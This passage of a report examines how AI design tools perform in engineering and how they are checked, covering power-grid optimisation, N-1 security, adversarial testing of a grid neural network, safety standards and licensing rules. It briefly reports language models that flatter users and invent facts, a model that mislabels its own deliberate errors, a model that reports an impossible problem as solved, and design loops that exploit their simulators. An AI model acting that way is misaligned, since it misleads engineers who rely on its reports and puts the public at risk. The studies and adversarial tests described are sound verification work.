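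One team withdrew in the first week, three became finalists, and two tested a complete engine. The team Fast and Fractured had used AI heavily to compare designs, and none of its members had worked on gas turbines before. It was the only finalist whose small test combustor lit at the first attempt, but in the full engine test its rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. MIT doesn't report whether design, manufacture or assembly was the cause, but the successful combustor test had provided no evidence about the rotor's clearance.

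The other team, 811 Crew, had more experience and resisted using AI. Its engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust, and the team won. MIT gives no thrust figure and doesn't report that either engine completed the five runs.

The organisers concluded that AI can greatly speed up this kind of engineering, that success depends on judgement, and that manufacturing is the bottleneck. Students had trouble with models that invented facts, flattered them and had a poor understanding of the physical world. In the last weeks they also had trouble with suppliers, who gave their deadlines little priority.

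The challenge can't show how much AI helped or hurt, because every team had access to it and chose how much to use. The team that used less AI also knew more about engines, and the organisers say performance rose strongly with year of study. Only two engines were tested, so a single late part or badly fitted bearing could have changed the outcome. The claim that AI sped up the work also lacks a comparison, because nobody measured how long these students would have taken without it.

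### How well do people catch the errors?

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 answers to basic questions in mechanics and electricity, two right and two wrong. The students accepted wrong answers in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). Students who used AI more frequently did worse, but with only four questions per student, the evidence for this is weak.

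The students caught 92% of errors, but half the answers they checked were wrong, and reviewers at work would usually see a much smaller share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 designs are faulty and engineers perform like these students. They would catch 46 and pass 4, but they would also reject 200 sound designs. About four out of five rejections would be false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking carefully.

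*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes exams in which 24 students criticised flawed solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The students averaged 21.2 points out of 25 on these critiques, compared with 19.1 on ordinary problems. They scored lower on the critique only for stress concentration, where Rape judged the AI's solution fundamentally flawed.

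One of Rape's examples shows how easily such errors get through. Claude had to make deliberate mistakes in a problem about two round rods and list those mistakes. It used $d^2$ for the area of a rod instead of $\pi d^2/4$, and wrote in the list that this makes the stresses 27% too large. It actually makes them 21% too small, so the rods look safer than they are. Claude also "corrected" an equation by reversing every sign, which leaves the equation unchanged. Rape's appendix includes both errors in the list without comment.

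Both experiments used students and textbook problems, so they don't measure how often practising engineers would notice a requirement missing from a complete design. That is probably harder, because there is no wrong line to find. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (Lucietto, 2026) examines a more realistic task, the electrical design for a heat pump, and finds that plausible AI recommendations often rest on incomplete assumptions.

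The order of work may matter as much as the reviewer's skill. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues from theory, not experiment, that a safety engineer who starts from an AI's draft will tend to think within its framing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgements gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice first. An engineer can apply this by writing down her own list of hazards and rough sizes for the main parts before she opens the model's design.

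A reviewer should also read the model's full response, not just its verdict. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved.

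## How do power grids and other infrastructure guard against bad designs?

Grid operators used software to find the cheapest plan long before anyone paired it with a language model, and they don't trust a plan just because it is cheap. They include possible equipment failures in the problem the software solves, then check the resulting plan in several other ways before acting on it.

### The problem operators solve

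The basic problem is optimal power flow, the one on which small language models kept most values in range but failed to balance the power. Piloto, Liguori and colleagues (2024), in *CANOS*, write it out in full. If generator $k$ produces $P_k$ megawatts, the plan minimises

$$\sum_k \left(c_{2k}P_k^2 + c_{1k}P_k\right)$$

where the constants $c$ describe each generator's costs. The plan has to meet these constraints:

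- Each generator's output and each bus voltage stays within its range.
- At every bus, the power coming in equals the power going out.
- The flow on each line obeys the physical equations that relate it to the voltages at both ends.
- No line carries more than its thermal limit, above which it could overheat.
- The voltage angles at the two ends of a line don't differ by too much.

The flow equations are nonlinear, so the problem is slow to solve on a large grid, and operators need a new answer every five to fifteen minutes. Baker, Kay and colleagues report in *AI-driven Grid Optimization Can Reduce Emissions* that many US operators solve a linear approximation instead. They then run an AC power flow, which solves the nonlinear equations while holding every generator except one at its planned output. That one, the slack generator, makes up the difference. On ten test networks, this shortcut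 led to an average of 2.75% more generation than the full solution for the same demand, so there is an incentive to find a better method.

### Surviving the loss of any one component

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a cheap power station to a city, each with a thermal limit of 100 MW. The city takes 160 MW from the station, so each line carries 80 MW. This plan is feasible in the sense that it meets every constraint listed above.

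Then a tree falls on one of the lines. If nobody changes the plan, the other line has to carry all 160 MW, which is 60% over its limit. It heats up and sags until it touches something or protective equipment disconnects it, and the city loses the whole 160 MW.

The N-1 rule is meant to prevent this. A grid with $N$ components must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Here the rule caps the transfer at 100 MW, because one line must be able to carry it alone. The other 60 MW must come from generators in the city. If their power costs 20 dollars more per megawatt-hour, the rule adds 60 × 20 = 1,200 dollars an hour, or about 10.5 million dollars a year.

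A score without the rule would count those 1,200 dollars as a saving. A simulation of the intact grid wouldn't reveal the problem either, since each line has 20 MW to spare.

The omission matters even more when deciding what to build. A third identical line would raise the N-1 cap to 200 MW, so the city could safely take all 160 MW of cheap power. A planner who applies the rule can weigh the cost of that line against the 10.5 million dollars a year it would save. A design loop that never simulates a line failure will remove the third line, as with the spare heat pump in Naples.

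The cap isn't always this strict, because operators often let a line exceed its normal limit for a short time after a failure. If one line could carry 120 MW for long enough to start generators in the city, the cap would be 120 MW and the rule would cost 800 dollars an hour.

Mathematically, the rule repeats the line limits for every possible failure:

$$|S_\ell^{(k)}| \le s_\ell \quad \text{for every surviving line } \ell \text{ and every } k = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

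Here $S_\ell^{(k)}$ is the flow on line $\ell$ after component $k$ fails, $s_\ell$ is the line's limit, and $k=0$ is the intact grid. Engineers call this security-constrained optimal power flow. PowerWorld's *Time Step Simulation*, a guide to grid software, describes the aim as operating so that "if contingencies occur they would not create security violations." PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, and its tariff calls for the "least cost security constrained economic dispatch", according to its *Real-time Dispatch* (2022).

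Checking for these failures takes a lot of computing, because a grid with 3,000 components has 3,000 possible single failures and about 4.5 million possible pairs. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives reliability assessments with millions of failure scenarios as one reason to want faster methods.

### AlphaEvolve's grid result

One faster method is to train a neural network on solved examples to predict the answer directly. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had helped improve such a network, increasing the share of problems for which the network could find a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%.

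AlphaEvolve's language model was improving a program here, not planning a grid. The announcement doesn't explain what AlphaEvolve changed, name the network or the test grids, or define "feasible".

The best guide to what "feasible" means here is CANOS, an earlier Google DeepMind network for the same problem. Piloto and colleagues call a solution feasible if it meets all the constraints listed above. If the 88% figure is based on the same definition, it covers power balance and the generator, voltage, line and angle limits for the grid as it stands at that moment, but not what happens if a line then fails.

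The CANOS paper describes its neural network as robust to "N-1 perturbations", which is easy to misread as meaning that its plans satisfy the N-1 rule. In half the examples of one dataset, Piloto and colleagues removed a random generator, line or transformer and asked for a good plan for the remaining grid. A network that does this well can respond after a failure, but the N-1 rule requires the plan made before the failure to survive it. In the two-line example, a perfect solver of the basic problem would send 160 MW over the intact grid and 100 MW over the grid with one line missing. Each plan is feasible for its own grid, but the 160 MW plan breaks the N-1 rule.

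About 12% of the plans still fail. An operator who needs a plan every five minutes needs 288 a day, so up to about 35 would fail each day, compared with about 248 at the old rate. Google DeepMind says the improvement greatly reduces the need for "other costly post-processing steps", which implies that some post-processing remains.

For CANOS, that step is the same AC power flow that operators run after the linear approximation. Before it, active power was out of balance by an average of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 MW per bus. The power flow restores the balance but can push other values over their limits. On a 500-bus grid, the slack generator, which has a maximum of 1,164 MW, ended up about 15 MW outside its range with CANOS, compared with 403 MW with the linear approximation that operators currently use.

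*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement and tests it on a 14-bus grid. A prediction that passes a strict feasibility check is kept unchanged. Any other prediction goes to a repair procedure based on power flow, which returns either a feasible plan or an explicit failure. If it returns a failure, the operator can fall back on a conventional solver.

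Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't report that any grid operator has used the improved network. The benefits calculated for CANOS are also hypothetical. Baker and colleagues estimate that AI-based optimisation could save 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if the whole United States adopted it, assuming that generation falls by about 2%.

### A low cost that hides an overloaded line

GridSFM, a neural network from Microsoft, has had a more detailed independent test. In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) ran it on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, before and after extra training on each grid. They compared the costs of its solutions with those from a conventional solver, Ipopt, and separately checked whether its solutions were physically valid.

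| Grid | Extra training examples | Typical cost gap | Typical largest imbalance at any bus | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |

On cost alone, the Texas model with 100 extra examples looks best, at less than half a percent from the solver's answer. Yet it overloaded a line in almost a quarter of the cases, more often than the model with 1,000 examples. Kemabonta and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its cost gap, so nothing in that choice favoured feasible predictions. (They validated the two models on different sets of scenarios, which may explain part of the difference in cost.)

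No prediction broke a voltage, angle or generator limit. The failures were in line loading and, as with the small language models, in power balance.

The predictions were more useful as starting points for the solver. With 1,000 extra examples, they made Ipopt 1.55 times as fast on the South Carolina grid, but the ordinary linear approximation made it 1.48 times as fast. On the Texas grid, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

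GridSFM also predicts whether a scenario has any feasible solution. Microsoft's *GridFM* reports a balanced accuracy of 95.3% for this classifier, which is the average of its accuracy on feasible and infeasible cases. In the South Carolina test, the original model labelled all 500 scenarios infeasible, although Ipopt solved 488 of them. After training on 100 or 1,000 examples, it labelled them all feasible. Its balanced accuracy was 50% in both cases, no better than guessing. The evidence is weak because only 12 scenarios were unsolved, and a different cut-off might have worked better. An operator would still want to test the classifier on their own grid before relying on it.

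Conventional solvers need a separate check too. One called PIPS reported success on 494 of the South Carolina scenarios, but the separate evaluation program found overloaded lines in 98.8% of cases. PIPS may apply the line limits slightly differently from that program.

*Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) looks for inconsistencies by describing the same grid in two ways. Bus numbers are only labels, so renumbering the buses shouldn't change the plan. On a 14-bus grid, renumbering changed GridSFM's reactive-power prediction by 30 MVAr, and reordering the table of lines changed it by 60 MVAr. Copies of GridSFM with random weights failed nearly the same tests, so the cause lies in the software, not the training. An inconsistency doesn't prove either plan wrong, because two different plans can both be optimal, but it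 would be a good reason to look closer.

### Searching for a network's mistakes

A neural network's average results on ordinary scenarios don't show how large its errors can get. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, used an optimiser to search for the worst errors made by an open-source version of CANOS that predicts voltages and power flows on a 14-bus grid. Voltages on this grid should not fall below 94% of their normal value.

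Parker started from a grid state $x_0$ in the training data and looked for the smallest change that would make the network and the physical equations disagree about whether the voltage at a chosen bus was acceptable:

$$\min_x \|x - x_0\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_{\text{network}}(x) \ge 0.94 \ \text{ and } \ v_{\text{physics}}(x) \le 0.90$$

Parker ran 90 searches, one from each of ten starting states for each of nine buses, and 65 succeeded. Most of these needed changes to only two inputs. In one case, lowering the voltage setting at a single generator bus by 0.04 was enough. The 25 failed searches don't show that those buses are safe, because the method can miss solutions that exist. Parker also held customer demand fixed, and he expects that varying it would produce worse errors.

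The mistakes often involved generator voltages close to their lower limit. Parker suggests adding more such examples to the training data, which might well fix many of the mistakes. The grid was small and Parker trained the network himself, so the success rate is little evidence of how well networks supplied by Google DeepMind or Microsoft would perform.

Parker trained the network only on the intact grid, but his ordinary test data included grids with one or two components missing, which makes the results relevant to the N-1 rule. On a standard measure of power imbalance, the network's average error was 0.04 on the training data, 0.3 on the states that the optimiser found by searching the intact grid, and 0.7 on the test data. Ordinary outages therefore led to larger errors than the deliberate search did.

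A design loop that used this neural network as its simulator could favor a design because the network wrongly predicted an acceptable voltage, just as the solar search exploited its ray-tracer. Running an AC power flow calculation on the winning design would reveal the error, because the calculation solves the equations that the network only approximates.

### What stands between a plan and the grid

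*2026 RF Planning Workshop Presentations* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, describes how planners check a grid model. They import the model, resolve any warnings and solve the power flow. They then load the solved case into another program for contingency analysis, which removes components and looks for overloads and bad voltages. Control rooms run similar checks during operation. PJM's control system continuously calculates the grid's state and determines whether it is secure, according to PJM documents quoted in ps-wiki's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch*.

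These calculations compare settled states, but the grid also has to move safely from one to the next. Engineers check this with stability studies, which simulate the seconds after a fault.

The two-line example also needs one. The power on a line depends on the angle $\delta$ between the voltages at its ends, $P = P_{\max}\sin\delta$. Suppose the operator stays within the 100 MW cap and $P_{\max}$ is 115 MW for each line. With both lines working, $230\sin\delta = 100$, so the angle is about 26°. If one line fails, $115\sin\delta = 100$, so the angle is about 60°. A settled state exists and the remaining line is within its thermal limit, so the plan passes contingency analysis.

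But the angle can't jump from 26° to 60°. Just after the failure the remaining line carries only 50 MW, while the turbine still supplies 100 MW to the generator, so the generator speeds up. It is turning too fast when it reaches 60° and overshoots. Beyond 60° the line takes more than 100 MW and slows it down, but beyond 120° the line takes less than 100 MW again and the generator runs away. The outcome depends on whether the line can remove the extra energy in time:

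$$\int_{26°}^{60°}(100 - 115\sin\delta)\,d\delta \approx 13.7 \qquad \int_{60°}^{120°}(115\sin\delta - 100)\,d\delta \approx 10.3$$

The generator gains more energy than the line can remove, so it falls out of step with the grid and has to disconnect. If $P_{\max}$ were 120 MW, the energy gained would be about 12.8 and the energy the line could remove would be about 15.5, so the generator would recover. This calculation treats the city as part of a much larger grid. It also ignores automatic controls, which help the generator recover, and the short circuit that often causes a line to fail, which makes recovery harder.

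Protection equipment on a power grid acts regardless of what anyone planned. A relay measures the current or voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker when the values appear dangerous. This protects the equipment but not necessarily the supply, because the power that a disconnected line was carrying shifts to other lines and may overload them. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada spread partly in this way.

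A person may also have to approve the plan. PJM (2020) told its regulator that its dispatch software ran automatically, but that a dispatcher had to approve each solution by hand before it took effect. This let dispatchers respond to changing conditions and comply with reliability standards. PJM was studying automatic approval at the time. Since June 2020 the software has run automatically every five minutes, and nobody can review thousands of possible failures in that time. The dispatcher can reject a plan that conflicts with something she knows, such as an approaching storm, but otherwise has to rely on the earlier checks.

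These layers are only partly independent, because the dispatch software, power flow, contingency analysis and stability study often share one model of the grid. If that model gives a line a limit of 120 MW and the real limit is 100 MW, a plan that overloads the line can pass all four. The relay is more independent because it measures the real current, but its settings still depend on engineers' own studies, and it acts only after a problem has started.

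### Spare pumps and separate cables

Water engineers have a version of the N-1 rule. The Recommended Standards for Water Works, which ten US states and Ontario publish together, require that with any one pump out of service, the others can still meet the maximum demand. If a station must deliver 100 litres a second with three equal pumps, each pump must deliver about 50 litres a second, because two must be enough. A design loop that assumes pumps never fail would choose three pumps of about 33 litres a second each.

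The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's General Design Criteria go further, requiring emergency cooling to work despite a single failure, even if the plant has also lost its connection to the grid. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure. By that definition, two backup pumps that share a power cable can't be relied on to back each other up, and neither can two transmission lines on the same towers. A simple N-1 check that removes one line at a time would miss the risk of losing both lines at once.

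The criteria also require designers to keep the protection system separate from the control system, so that a fault in the controls can't disable the protection. An optimiser that minimised only cost would tend to combine the two, because sharing sensors and cables is cheaper.

### Google's data-centre cooling in 2018

Google faced a related problem when it let an AI system directly control the cooling in its data centres. The system used neural networks but no language model. Google and DeepMind reported in August 2018 that every five minutes it predicted how much energy various combinations of settings would use, then chose the combination with the lowest use that met a list of safety constraints.

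The data-centre operators had written that list. The local control system then checked each instruction against a separate list of its own. The AI also discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Operators could take over at any time, which returned control to the older automatic rules. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. After several months, Google reported savings of about 30%.

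Jim Gao of Google told Trellis, a business news site, that the system was live in several data centres and had suggested measures that engineers hadn't thought of. For example, it reduced the flow of water that carries heat away, where the conventional approach was to increase it. A second list of constraints helps if an unfamiliar idea like this turns out to be bad, as long as one of the lists contains the constraint it breaks.

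### Where language models are in use

Google DeepMind says Google routinely uses AlphaEvolve, a language-model design loop, to help design its AI chips, and that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits is part of the next generation. Outside Google, FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 km a year. If both figures describe the same routes, those routes total about 145,000 km a year, so this is a fairly small application.

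Circuit designs and vehicle routes are easier to check than the design of a grid. Engineers can compare a new circuit with the old one, and a dispatcher can see whether a route visits every stop and go back to the old route the next day. A utility that leaves out a transmission line may not discover the mistake until another line fails, and building the missing one takes years.

Some language models in the power industry work with documents. For example, PCI Energy Solutions sells a chatbot that answers questions about grid operators' manuals. The company's claim that over half of North American power "is optimized using the PCI Platform" refers to its wider software, not the chatbot.

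Other reported uses of AI probably don't involve language models. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that these two US power companies saved 20 million dollars through dispatch optimisation and up to 100,000 dollars an hour through forecasting. Companies did both with other methods long before language models existed.

Several planning projects are still under way. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes a multi-year effort with PJM to build tools that process applications from new power plants faster. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that MIT and ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, are working on machine learning for the same kind of planning. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for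 connection studies and real-time operator support.

New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned that "growing dependency" is a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Dependency could weaken the layers described above if planners stopped practising the calculations they need to recognise a bad plan.

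## What do safety standards and laws require?

The N-1 rule applies to a grid plan whether a planner, a solver or a neural network drew it up. Most engineering rules likewise set conditions for the finished design. A few also cover the tools and people that produce it, and those are harder to apply when a language model did much of the work.

### Random failures and design errors

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as a valve that must open when pressure rises. Its main general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. In the pump station described earlier, the standard would apply to automatic surge protection but not to the pipe, which has to meet piping codes.

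Suppose the station has a battery-powered system that opens a relief valve when the pumps lose power, so that the returning surge can escape. If the power fails once a year and the water company will accept one burst main in 400 years, the system must fail in no more than one power cut in 400, a probability of 0.0025. IEC 61508 groups targets for failure probability into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2.

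| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Another person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Another person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | Another department or organisation |
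| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Another organisation |

A novel or complex design calls for the more independent assessor where the table gives a choice. The output of a design loop would often be novel or complex.

Engineers can calculate whether a system meets its target for *random failures*, which come from wear and decay in hardware. If dangerous faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and engineers test the system at intervals of $T$, each fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The chance that the system is broken when needed is therefore about $\lambda T/2$. If a dangerous fault occurs once every 100 years on average and engineers test the system every six months, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.0025, which just meets the target.

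A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and it happens again whenever the same conditions arise. Suppose the designer sets the relief valve to open 8 seconds after a power cut, but the surge returns after 5. A second controller with the same setting would open its valve just as late. The six-monthly test would not reveal the mistake if it only confirmed that the valve opens.

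Failures caused by a design loop's mistakes are systematic failures. IEC 61508 sets no target rate for these, because a mistake such as a wrong delay is either in the design or not. The standard instead requires engineers to use methods that prevent or find mistakes, such as reviews and structured testing, and to apply them more rigorously at higher safety integrity levels.

### Does the language model need qualifying?

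Tools can put mistakes into a design, so the standard covers them too. Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies to software used to develop a safety system as well as software inside one. It has three classes of offline tool:

- T1 tools, such as a text editor, produce nothing that ends up in the running software.
- T2 tools test or check the software. They can miss an error but can't create one.
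- T3 tools, such as a compiler, produce something that does end up in the running software, including its data.

A language model that writes the relief valve's program, or picks its 8-second delay, would be a T3 tool. If the model picks only the pipe's diameter, these classes don't apply, although a bad choice could be just as dangerous.

*Qualifying* a tool means collecting evidence that engineers can trust it for a particular job. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, lists ways to do this under various standards. An engineer can test the tool against requirements for its behaviour, point to a long history of successful use, rely on built-in error detection, or show that the tool's makers followed a safety standard.

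Few of these methods suit a language model. No requirements specify which design it should produce for each prompt, and the same prompt can lead to different designs. A history of successful use is weaker evidence after an update, because IEC 61508 requires engineers to qualify each new version of a tool, and suppliers replace their models every few months. Error detection is more promising, but it requires checking the output.

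Aviation has a clearer rule for tools whose output engineers check. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is meant to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process replaced, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool at one of five levels. For the most critical software, a tool that could insert an error needs the strictest level, TQL-1. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers skip other checks because of it.

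EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* officially recognizes DO-330 in Europe. AdaCore, a software company, explains that other industries can also adopt DO-330 if they define their own criteria for when a tool needs qualifying.

The aviation rule doesn't require an engineer who fully verifies a language model's design to qualify the model. That seems right, and it avoids a task that nobody knows how to do. Safety standards in general accept a tool that makes few errors or whose errors can't affect safety, since LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* describes the risk from such a tool as acceptable.

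But if an engineer accepts a design because it passed the scoring function, the scoring function is the tool that needs to be qualified. It is usually an ordinary program with a fixed version, so she can test it with conventional methods.

Those tests may still give overly favourable results, because a design loop tries many candidates. Suppose a checking program misses 1% of unsafe designs. A loop that submits 50 unsafe designs has a 39% chance of getting at least one through, if the misses are independent. Candidates in a loop resemble one another, which would lower that figure, but the loop also builds on any unsafe design that passes with a good score. An engineer should therefore test the scoring function on both ordinary designs and designs from a search meant to defeat it.

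"Fully verified" also means verified only against written requirements. If those omit power failures, the pump station will pass with its surge problem untouched.

### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI used inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety system, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. The last use would include a language model choosing the relief valve's delay.

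TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes by how well existing methods can establish its safety. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but extra measures can make up the difference. For Class III, nobody has identified measures that would be enough. A large language model is not in Class I, because reviewers can't read its weights the way they can read source code. Whether it belongs in Class II for design work probably depends on how much the assessor relies on checks of its output.

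TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), which can contain them. According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 has the same scope as TR 5469 and covers AI that engineers use to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. Part 1, which will hold the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so engineers can't yet rely on TS 22440 to settle how to qualify a language model.

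### Does the EU AI Act reach a design tool?

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, to *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

These duties were to begin in August 2026 for infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, infrastructure systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use must comply by August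 2030 even without such a change.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A safety component is now a component of a product or AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

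On a plain reading, this doesn't cover a language model used only for design. The model isn't a component of the finished pump station, and it plays no part in managing the station or supplying water. McCann FitzGerald also reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the user must be an organisation officially designated as a critical entity. A water company might be one, but the engineering consultancy it hires to design the station probably isn't.

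However, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that a system can qualify as high-risk because of the consequences of its failure, even if nobody intended it for safety. A design tool could arguably qualify on this basis, since picking too weak a pipe is dangerous.

But the European Commission appears to read that route narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). One example is an AI system that forecasts imbalances on a power grid. Its errors could affect the grid's stability, but the Commission doesn't consider it high-risk, because there is no direct link between the system and the harm. The Commission also excludes a system that analyses anomalies in grid data to suggest future improvements. A design tool is further from the harm than either system. But none of the infrastructure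 examples is a tool for designing new plant, and the draft came out in May, before the amended definition became law.

So the Act probably leaves AI design tools to be governed by the rules for the products they design. In Europe, a stent must satisfy medical-device law no matter how its maker chose the shape of its crowns.

### Advice to infrastructure operators

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the other seven. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can produce plausible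 but false statements. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

The agencies wrote this warning for AI connected to working plants, not for design loops in engineering offices. They note that language models typically operate on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. But setting the relief valve's delay is a safety decision whether a model does it during a power cut or two years before construction. In the second case, an engineer has two years to check the delay. If nobody does, the model has in effect made the safety decision that the agencies warn against.

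In the same guidance, the agencies tell operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside companies. They list network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information among the data that most need protection, because these stay useful to an attacker for years. A design loop works better with this information, so an engineer who withholds a station's drawings from a hosted model protects them but makes the model more likely to miss a constraint they show. She could avoid this choice by running an open-weight model on her own computers, though it would probably be less capable.

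The guidance is voluntary. The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs, which for some design problems would mean a conventional solver.

### Who answers for the design?

Licensing boards and professional bodies agree that the engineer is responsible for the design. NCEES, the US council of state licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces the statement and notes that it isn't Idaho law. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep "ultimate responsibility" and must check AI output independently before using it. They also must not use AI to work outside their own competence, so an engineer who isn't competent to design a bridge can't have a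 model design it instead.

*Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, states that engineers' existing duties continue when they use AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) holds AI-assisted work to the same safety standards as traditional work.

Under an older rule of the American boards, which may be harder to satisfy, an engineer who certifies a design must have been in *responsible charge* of it. In North Carolina, this means having "full professional knowledge of and control over" the work, according to NCDOT training slides (2026). The engineer must know the work's limitations and special requirements, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and have authority to change or reject the work throughout its development.

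Suppose an engineer starts a design loop in the evening and reads only the winning design the next morning. She can reject it, but she took no part in the decisions that led to it and may be unable to explain them, so it is doubtful that she was in responsible charge. If she wrote the constraints, read the record of rejected designs and can explain why the winning design is good, her claim to have been in responsible charge is much stronger, even though the model chose every number.

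Records would help the engineer show that she was in responsible charge. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) tell engineers to keep all data inputs, processing methods and validation procedures in a form that supports this claim. A loop like AutoEnergyDesign records much of this automatically, but its log can't show that she considered power failures if neither she nor the model did.

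A licensing board can restrict an engineer's practice or make her retrain if she breaks its rules, so she has good reason to check her work. But the threat can't help her recognise a hazard she has never heard of. Many US states also exempt at least some engineers who work for manufacturers, so a stent designer may never need a licence.

### An assurance case for the pump station

An *assurance case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a specific claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The nuclear industry calls a similar argument a safety demonstration. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, publishes a guide to licensing nuclear software that begins with a chapter on safety demonstrations.

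For the pump station, the claim might be: "At flows up to 100 litres a second, this station will supply the tank for 25 years without bursting the main or drawing in contaminated water, except at a rate the water company has accepted." An engineer could support it like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints are complete enough | Separate hazard analyses by two teams; records of accidents at similar stations; a published surge checklist | Both teams overlooked the same hazard |
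| The design meets every written constraint | Calculations in surge software that the loop never used; a check by hand | Both calculations use the same wrong pipe data |
| The calculations match the real station | Pressure measurements during a deliberate power cut before the station opens | The test missed the worst combination of flow and tank level |
| The search didn't use up the safety margin | Comparison with ordinary stations; tests on scenarios held back from the search | The ordinary stations have a margin that nobody wrote down |
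| The station stays within the assumptions | Pressure logging; a new review before any change to pumps or controls | Someone changes a delay setting without a review |

The deliberate power cut is especially valuable because it tests the whole station, including details missing from a simulator. The engineer would start at low flow, where a surge can do less damage. But a test on one day gives no evidence about corrosion after 20 years.

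The first step is the most open to doubt, because its evidence shows that competent people looked for hazards in sensible ways, but not that they found them all. The other steps depend on it, since each concerns constraints or conditions that somebody has already identified.

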